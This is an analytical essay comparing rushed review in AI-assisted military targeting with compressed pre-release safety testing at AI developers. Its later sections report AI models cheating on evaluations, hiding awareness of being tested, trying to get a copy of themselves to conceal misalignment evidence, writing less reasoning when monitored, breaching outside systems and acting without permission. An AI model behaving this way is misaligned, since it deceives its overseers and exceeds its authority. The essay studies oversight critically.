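Feedback can also come too late to help anyone reviewing targets in the same campaign. The public learned only in August 2026 that the Defense Department had acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two 2025 strikes in Yemen, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, then launched at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026, a record, as DeCamp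 (2026) notes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. Africa Command's own reviewers may still see figures that the public does not.

### Hard cases

On the night of 21 June 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on the Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes. The pilots had no time to reconsider whether to strike or which weapon to use. In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, guest author Burak Oktenli presents this operation, Midnight Hammer, as a model for command at machine speed. Planners had spent years matching the weapon to the targets, testing it and settling the number of bombs. Oktenli contrasts it with Operation Epic Fury, the much larger campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. He thinks the compressed schedule of that campaign removed the moment when somebody would have checked the data.

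Midnight Hammer easily meets the condition of enough time, provided the inspector counts the time spent across the whole process and not just on the last step. It also had an advantage that most operations lack, because a uranium plant under a mountain is unlikely to move or change use. Oktenli accepts that this made the problem easier, but replies that the school at Minab was not hard to identify either, and that the failure there was that no step required anyone to ask whether old data was still accurate.

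CNN's reporting weakens that reply because it describes commanders bypassing a database notice that did require an update. The Minab building had also been in American files for years, so in one sense it was as well prepared a target as Fordow. The difference was how recently anyone had checked the file against the actual site. An inspector therefore needs to know when someone last looked at fresh evidence, as well as the total time.

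Oktenli's proposal survives this objection. He wants NATO to require a fixed point before any strike where others can check who authorised the force and whether the data was current. Allied commanders already have "red cards", the right to keep their own forces out of a strike that breaks national rules. A commander cannot use that right if the whole cycle lasts a few seconds.

A slow review fails if its members only reread the same outdated file, as they did in the three meetings on the Belgrade target. It can also fail because the fact that should stop the strike is too new to be in any file, as happened at El Buur. That strike followed months of "target development", and a Pentagon investigation published by The Intercept found that staff had followed standard procedures. But months of preparation could not show who would get into the truck that day. Qasim, the dead woman's brother, passed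 it on the road, saw her in the passenger seat with her daughter on her lap, and waved and honked.

A reviewer may check one attribute well and nothing else. Palantir engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the company offers software that searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The customer sets the radius and chooses the lists to search, which always include the no-strike list. Halving the radius leaves three-quarters of the original area unsearched. A search like this could be excellent at finding a registered hospital 200 metres away, but it cannot establish that the man in the building is a fighter, or that his cousins have not moved in since the lists were made. The danger is that the next officer sees "collateral check complete" in the file and assumes that somebody has checked everything.

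An army might also audit a sample instead of checking every case, as Israeli intelligence staff reportedly did before the army approved Lavender for general use. Suppose a list of 10,000 people contains 500 who don't belong on it. A random audit of 400 entries would find about 20 of them, enough to estimate an error rate of 5 percent, give or take two points. The other 480 or so would stay on the list. So the audit can be an effective review of whether to use the list at all, but nobody has reviewed the decision to strike any particular person outside the sample. Checking only a sample might be acceptable for parking fines, because drivers can appeal, but a lethal strike can't be reversed on appeal.

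### The case for fast targeting

Defenders of fast targeting can accept these four conditions and argue that speed is compatible with them. In the Fordow case, analysts and engineers had done the substantive work long before, and all that remained in the final seconds was to carry out a decision that was already sound, so hurrying that step did no harm.

Supporters of these tools also argue that machines free people for judgement. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that analysts used to spend 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks, and describes the tools as built to "amplify human judgment". Palantir's engineers argue more specifically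 that aid workers' reports, videos and social media posts hold a great deal of information about where civilians are, which staff can hardly work through by hand at the speed of a campaign. If software can, a reviewer gets evidence she would otherwise never have seen. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous targeting, concedes there is a serious case for it, because AI handles information at a scale and speed that no human team can match.

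Delaying a strike can also lead to deaths. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired their Scud missiles and drove away before American aircraft could hit them. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at first every bomb dropped there needed approval from the four-star head of Central Command. He says restrictive rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

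All of this supports checking earlier and with better tools more than it supports checking less. The delays that Deptula describes came from rules about who had to sign off and how certain they had to be that no civilian would die. Software might help a planner reach that certainty sooner, and a government that finds the rule too strict can change it openly. Nobody can know what would have happened if Omar had been killed, and anyone who counts the people faster approvals would have saved also needs to count the people they would have killed by mistake.

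Stanley gives numbers for targets, users and time saved, but none for mistakes. He says targeting timelines shrank from days to seconds and the time to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. Neither figure measures how long a person looks at a target. Fecteau writes that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide, but he mostly cites doctrine, which describes what should happen. Three researchers at the institute that published Oktenli write in RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that the degree of human oversight in the Iran campaign is unclear.

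Whether the tools give reviewers more to look at depends on what armies ask for. According to the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, targeting systems are optimised to find and nominate targets, not to limit civilian harm. Palantir's radius search is a counterexample. Deptula likes such tools, but he told the magazine that he would not use them in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, because the important ones would be infrastructure and commanders in deep bunkers, far from civilians. But an unnamed defence official in the same article said that the risk to civilians is much higher when a force uses speed to its advantage. If many commanders share Deptula's view, they would drop these checks in the war with the most targets.

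### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

If AI-assisted targeting gives reviewers better evidence, civilian harm per strike should fall after it is introduced, other things being equal. Shabibi (2026) looked for such a fall in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation jointly published by The Intercept and Airwars on 18 November 2026. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, had reported that the project's image-recognition models reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi could therefore compare Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that date. The figures in the first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row divides deaths by strikes.

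| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The higher toll is weak evidence because the counts are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, so the difference between those rates could easily be chance.

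A bigger problem is that much else changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

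The pace of strikes also varied in the years before Maven. The War Horse reports that the Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, and cites Airwars data showing 19 strikes that year. If that count uses the same definition as the later study, about 45 of the 64 strikes before Maven came in 2017, so the pace had more than doubled before Maven could have had any effect.

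Shabibi says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim, but does not claim that Maven caused the rise. That is a fair reading of the numbers. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somali figures don't support this, but they can't refute it either, since the toll might have been worse without the software.

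The early models were poor. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first generation detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times with less than 10 percent. Those figures were not specific to Somalia, and footage from Somalia had helped to train the models. By 2024, according to figures repeated in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026), Maven recognised tanks about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell to about 30 percent in snow. These figures are weak evidence about the software that the United States used over Iran two years later.

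In 2019, American forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven correctly detected a vehicle nearby, but someone still had to work out who was in it, and better vehicle recognition would not have helped with that. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version of the investigation, recounts that human observers had missed the vehicle and that the ground commander called in an attack after Maven detected it. According to a survivor called Barakat, it was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. His two friends died, and he lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

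### What casualty figures cannot separate

Oliverio reported that witnesses at a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission doubted that human approval ensures human control. The hearing was announced as *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Its five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. Nobody appeared for the Pentagon or Palantir. The witnesses gave a reasoned warning about control, but their testimony does not establish whether AI has raised or lowered the number of deaths.

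The military's own records may not settle that either. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify the targets of recent strikes in Iraq. Airwars identified one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When The Independent followed this up in *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026), Central Command said it did not know whether AI had played a part. If the military can't tell which strikes involved AI, nobody can compare those strikes with the rest.

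Even perfect logs would not separate the effect of review on civilian deaths from the effects of the rules, the weapons and the enemy's conduct. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that Israel's own military data indicate that 83 percent of the Palestinians its forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. Software sped up the targeting there, but the army's looser limits on civilian deaths and its one-ton bombs would have raised the toll without it. The toll also rises when fighters shelter among civilians and falls when residents flee, however careful the strike. Writing about the Minab strike, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that the problem is how the Pentagon selects targets, with or without AI. If that's right, the review could be bad even if a comparison of strikes before and after Maven found no change.

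To isolate the effect of review, a researcher would need a date on which the time per case changed and little else did, as when patent examiners were promoted. Such dates are rare in war, and in Gaza the rules and the pace of bombing changed on the same day.

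## Safety testing at AI developers under competition

Testing at AI developers has sped up while the models, the tests and the competition have also changed, so nobody can isolate the effect of haste. Individual releases can still be compared by how long the testers had, how much of the testing they finished and how far the company let the results change its plans. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released several models within weeks of each other but also cancelled one because of its test results.

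### From months to days

In May 2024 OpenAI launched its AI model GPT-4o. Two months later The Washington Post reported that the company had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. A member of the team responsible for the tests confirmed this, saying that a week had been enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed" and OpenAI was rethinking its whole approach.

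Sources also said that OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. A tester who finds a problem after the invitations go out is asking the company for much more than one who finds it before anyone has set a date, although the company can still cancel the launch. An OpenAI spokesman agreed that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

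More than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, also tried successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. The last six weeks or so of this testing came too late to affect the launch on 13 May, although OpenAI held back the new voice features until later that summer. The two accounts are compatible because the outside testers spent months looking for ways to make the model misbehave, while OpenAI's own team had a week to measure the dangerous capabilities listed in the company's safety framework.

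Two former employees described a wider pattern. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling future systems, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, said in a podcast interview that he had seen safety work rushed to meet shipping dates. Saunders had left in February, so he was describing earlier releases.

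In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its testers just days to check its models for safety. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week by the time of the report, according to City AM's account of it, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change reckless and said the company should be getting more cautious.

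Going from six months to six days cuts the time by about 97 percent. But calendar days are a poor measure of testing, since they don't show how many people were working or how much of the work was automated. Later that month, when OpenAI announced a new version of its safety framework, it said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had built automated tests to keep up, and that experts would still do slower "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

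Faster tests are a fair reason to shorten safety testing when somebody has already turned the question into a test. A set of hacking exercises can run overnight on a new model, and waiting six months would add nothing. Faster tests don't help much with unexpected results, because people still have to work out what those mean. The Financial Times's sources also said that staff had less time to reduce the risks they found, and faster tests don't fix that.

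The pace has risen since then. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October.

### How long outside evaluators had

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access and time. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. It assessed whether GPT-5 might cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, but not the model's alignment or the risk that people would misuse it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. An evaluator with no deadline would still have needed those answers, because only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

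The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026. According to the institute's summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none, but warned that a model might attempt sabotage extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

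Even in three days, the institute found that Opus 4.6 was slightly better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, at recognising tests but much less likely to mention that it might be in one. When shown two conversations and asked which was the test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5. A tester who counted only these remarks would have concluded that the new model was less aware of being tested.

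Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. It saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but it thought the results would reveal little because the model's output so often referred to being tested. Developing better experiments would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence either way. Anthropic had released the model by 6 February, at most 13 days after Apollo received the first version.

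Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that statement. It had no obligation to wait for Apollo's conclusions, much as an American commander may strike without the optional vetting by the intelligence agencies. Apollo faced both a deadline and the lack of any good method, at the time, for testing a model that recognises tests. A later release date would have given Apollo a chance to develop one.

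In April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that outside testers working for the company had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking request they had verified. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), by the AI news site Transformer, points out that the UK institute could not run the tests it needed to confirm this, and concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word. The fix may well have worked, but the institute's check applied to an earlier version of the safeguards, much as a collateral damage estimate finished hours before a strike applies to earlier conditions.

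METR had a different difficulty when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Sol sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that held information about the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR considered none of these estimates robust. More days of the same testing would have narrowed each estimate without showing which to use.

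METR (2026) also reported that OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that it might be more worried if a later model appeared to behave much better, because that model could have learned to evade the monitoring. To rule this out, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before a release doesn't provide.

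The next model, GPT-6 Astra, appeared to behave better. OpenAI reported in its system card that it had simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work, and that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's awareness of tests limited what its alignment results could show. According to MindStudio, a software vendor's blog, Astra wrote down less of its reasoning, or none, in some security tests when it believed that somebody was monitoring it. This resembles the problem METR had described, although a monitor that watched the model's actions caught every successful attempt in the same experiment. The halved count is evidence of progress because OpenAI has the internal access that METR lacked, but it comes from the company selling the model.

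MindStudio adds that Apollo's testing of Astra lasted three days. METR's four weeks in 2025 and Apollo's three days in 2026 don't establish a trend, because the two groups do different work. In each of the recent cases, though, the evaluators said which questions they had been unable to answer, and the developer released the model anyway.

### A model that helped to test itself

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, "under time pressure", to debug the software that tested that same model, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and warned that a misaligned model could tamper with the tools meant to measure it. It added that, with development timelines still compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

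Anthropic judged the risk small this time because it considered models from its current training unlikely to have dangerous goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second finding relied partly on tests that the model had helped to repair, but also on the UK institute's own tests and on what Anthropic's staff had seen of the model at work inside the company.

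There is also a good argument for the automation. In one part of the assessment, an older model, Opus 4.5, conducted and scored about 2,400 investigations of Opus 4.6's behavior. Reading each record for ten minutes would take one person 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Staff did read some of the worst-scoring conversations and found, for instance, that Opus 4.6 would write hate speech if told it was for training a filter. Without the automated scoring, they would not have known which conversations to read.

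Anthropic also kept checking its test results after the release. Using an improved program for detecting cheating, it found a few more answers that the model had reached by unintended means, and it lowered several published scores by a fraction of a point.

### Results that didn't stop a release

A complete set of tests is of little use if the company discounts the one result that indicates a problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew it three days later, according to FXStreet (2025).

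Before its release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although its staff had been discussing that risk for some time. The company released the update because of the favourable results and later said this was the wrong decision.

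FXStreet wrote that OpenAI had ignored its experts. OpenAI's own account is slightly more favourable to the company. It says that the testers hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The testers had doubts but couldn't give specific grounds for rejecting the release, and because the measurements favoured it, those doubts weren't enough to block it.

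Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing test as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely. That may be true, but OpenAI doesn't mention a shortage of time in its explanation. Another week would have helped only if somebody had used it to find out what felt wrong about the update and build a test for it. Haste could have made that work less likely, but nobody has shown that it did.

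A developer can also get a test result near its own limit and then base its decision on other evidence. Anthropic uses short benchmark tasks to rule out that a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 scored roughly at the level above which those tasks could no longer rule this out. Anthropic then relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could do the whole job, although some thought it might with sufficiently powerful supporting software.

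The employees who answered were probably right, since a job involves much more than a series of short tasks. But they worked for the company that was waiting to release the model, and a fixed score would not have depended on their opinion. Anthropic also saw this problem, and had already promised a sabotage risk report for each such model so that it would not have to rely on such subjective judgements. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, a few days after the release.

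### Approving code and agents' actions

Staff at an AI developer have more to review than models awaiting release. They also use agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or command line. Agents write code that somebody should read before it goes into use, and they request permission for actions such as deleting files. If an engineer supervises five agents and each sends a request every two minutes, she gets 150 requests an hour, which leaves 24 seconds for each if she does nothing else.

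*Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 percent of its permission requests. As with target nominations, the rate doesn't show whether users read the requests, because most are probably harmless and would be approved either way. Anthropic was concerned that users stop paying attention after so many requests, so it introduced a second model to approve the routine ones. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the second model missed 17 percent. Without the same figure for tired users, it is hard to tell whether the model is better or worse than the human review it replaced.

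Many experienced users of AI agents no longer approve each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening, which may be a better use of their attention when mistakes unfold slowly and can be reversed. But intervening after the fact can't take back an email or restore a deleted database that has no backup.

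Approval systems also depend on the agent asking for permission. Anthropic's testers found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking first. Such actions never reach the approval queue, so a developer that wants to catch them has to monitor what its agents do.

Monitoring also produces a queue of alerts. Since August 2026, OpenAI has expected its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to both Fortune (2026) and the company. The agent is therefore supposed to stop when staff run out of time, whereas a patent application tends to succeed when the patent office's examiners run out of time. OpenAI's default is much safer, provided that false alarms don't become so common that staff start clearing alerts by habit.

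### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI has also slowed down when doing so was expensive. In July 2026, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained to work for long periods, which a limited number of staff had been using. According to the paper, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not detected. The company suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. Although the earlier tests were incomplete, the limited trial worked as a review because the company was monitoring the model and could withdraw it.

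A more serious failure followed when OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

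OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered, and many research jobs had not yet moved to safer systems. By accepting these delays, OpenAI showed that it cared about more than speed.

But the pause followed a breach, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI responds to failures than of how well its reviews prevent them. OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Like the American analysts who updated the records on missile launchers first, the company left itself open to mistakes in the cases that looked safe.

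OpenAI acted earlier with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it concluded that the model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a delay to the release the same day, out of concern that hackers could use the model to overwhelm human defenders. Astra came out in September, so the delay lasted weeks. That was long enough if the new safeguards took only weeks to build, and the length of a delay is weak evidence of whether the work was done.

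Anthropic, which had disclosed breaches by its own models on 30 July, responded by stopping its tests of how well the models could hack. This protected outsiders from the tests, but Anthropic learned less about a dangerous ability while they were stopped.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. She thinks developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. The article cautions that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time, and that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last.

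Axios also lists people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar; its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The company was facing harder safety decisions and had lost some of the people with the most experience of making them. The list alone is not evidence that any of them objected to the pace.

In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog on 7 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the need to build defences against dangerous AI must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes (Willison, 2026). The company had to stop again that month, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing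 frontier AI risk*, November 2026). This pause was also a reaction to something that had already gone wrong, but the incident appears to have been smaller than the breach at Hugging Face, and the response was just as large.

### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a working review, because it came before any harm to the public. The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. Reuters and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed the story the same day.

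Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had got worse in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it would continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called the decision not to release the model a rare case of a major developer dropping a release on safety grounds. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the decision and that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

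The company had strong reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, which is what customers pay for. The company was also releasing models very quickly, so a safety team can evidently stop a launch even when the schedule is full.

As with the sycophantic update of 2025, people testing the 2026 model noticed something wrong with how it behaved. The 2025 testers had only an impression to set against favourable metrics, but in 2026 OpenAI had tests for deception and for exceeding a task's limits. The model scored worse on these than the one already on sale, so Jain could point to a measured decline. OpenAI may also have become more cautious after its incidents over the summer, and two cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

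The cancellation was probably easier for OpenAI than giving up a day's strikes would have been for an air force. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so the decision seems to have delayed the company by about a month. A developer whose only competitive model had failed would have faced a much harder choice.

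It is also a single rejection, and outsiders don't know how many models came close to the limit and were still released. OpenAI could address this by publishing the scores it requires for release and the cancelled model's scores.

### The author of the safety reports resigns

Five days after the cancellation became public, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had left OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That is an average of one launch every three and a half months. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He thought the company's problem was a lack of the kind of rigour that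 people expect at a nuclear power plant, not the lack of a rule.

Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account of his essay. He gave the breach at Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

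That reply doesn't address his point, since a company can improve its safeguards after every failure and still have bigger failures each time. But OpenAI's method has more merit than Robinson's phrase suggests. Tests missed the long-running model's faults, which were discovered only because staff used it, and more careful planning might not have found them. Developers of new AI models also can't rely on decades of experience with how their systems fail, as nuclear plant operators can.

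Robinson is only one witness, but he is well placed and, unlike most people who have described hurried targeting, made his criticism under his own name. His argument applies most strongly to failures that affect people outside the company. In July OpenAI could suspend its staff's access to a misbehaving model, but it could not undo the breach at Hugging Face.

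## Which rules hold under pressure

The way an army or company writes a rule affects how easily someone in a hurry can set it aside, even if Robinson is right that OpenAI needs rigour more than rules.

### What makes a rule hard to set aside

A failed check can produce either a warning or a block. Commanders could override the warnings on the Iranian target files, but a block requires them to act before they can proceed. If targeting software withheld the coordinates of any building without a photograph from the past month, an officer who wanted to strike would have to get the photograph or find someone with the authority to waive the requirement.

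The authority to waive the check shouldn't belong to the person who has to deliver the targets. Giving it to someone more senior helps partly because senior people are busy. Suppose 400 files contain outdated intelligence and a general must spend ten minutes on each waiver. Waiving the check for all of them would take almost 67 hours, so analysts would probably update most of the files instead. A general could avoid this work by signing one waiver for the whole list, unless the rule forbids it.

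Each waiver should leave a record with a name and a reason, and somebody has to count the records. An auditor can learn very little from one waiver, but a jump from three a week to 300 would be hard to explain away.

Who controls the reviewer's career also matters. ProPublica reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the military's top lawyers a month after he took charge of the Pentagon. He has called military lawyers "roadblocks". The lawyers below them could still object to a strike, but they had new reason to wonder whether objecting might hurt their careers. Safety staff who own shares in their AI company have a milder version of this problem, because a delay they recommend may lower the shares' value.

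Review capacity has to grow with the number of cases, or the rule has to limit cases to the number the staff can check. For example, if no reviewer may approve more than 40 targets a day, a commander with 20 reviewers who wants 1,000 targets a day must find five more reviewers or settle for 800.

Some rules also let outsiders see when somebody breaks them. For example, anyone could check a promise to give outside testers each model 30 days before release by comparing the dates. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI's safeguards have "sufficiently" minimised a risk, as its 2025 framework requires. But a rule that is easier to check isn't always better, since 30 days with poor access may achieve less than three days with good access.

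A block without exceptions could leave soldiers under fire without air support, and a rule that is very hard to waive makes it more tempting to record a planned strike as self-defence. Nobody has compared these features in a controlled test, so the evidence for them comes from rules that failed or held in practice.

### A plan that lapsed without a decision

In August 2021 an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives. A year later the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. Specialists at the regional commands would map where civilians lived and investigate reports of deaths. Red teams would argue against strike plans and look for mistaken targets.

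The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully completed any of the 11 objectives. The department had made real progress up to February 2025. The report's main text lists seven objectives as mostly complete by then and four as partly complete, while an appendix lists six and five.

The plan had weaknesses from the start. Fourteen or fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee of senior officials didn't settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, and even then it assigned some actions simply to "combatant commands". The tracking system relied on each command's reports about its own progress. Officials refused to let the inspectors watch a committee meeting or use the tracking tool. The Joint Staff disputes part of this, saying it had verified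 the commands' reports and asked for supporting documents.

In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed to eliminate or greatly reduce parts of the programme. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the work had stopped anyway. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army had ended funding for a shared database of civilian harm, which was still unusable when staff tested it. One command had cut most of its staff for this work by March 2025, and an official at another didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. Officials expected the rule to be dropped and stopped following it without needing a waiver.

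The staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises the commands, fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. That figure comes from an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Another account gives seven, probably because it leaves out two members of the military. Central Command, which ran the war in Iran, kept one person from a team of 10 or 16 (sources differ), although ProPublica reports that it refilled "a handful" of the posts for the war.

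Congress had written the centre and the civilian-harm policy into law. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by an employee of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, points out that this prevented the Pentagon from abolishing either by itself. The centre stayed open, but the law did not keep it staffed. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the plan needed $72.8 million a year. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, after the Pentagon had cut the money from its own request.

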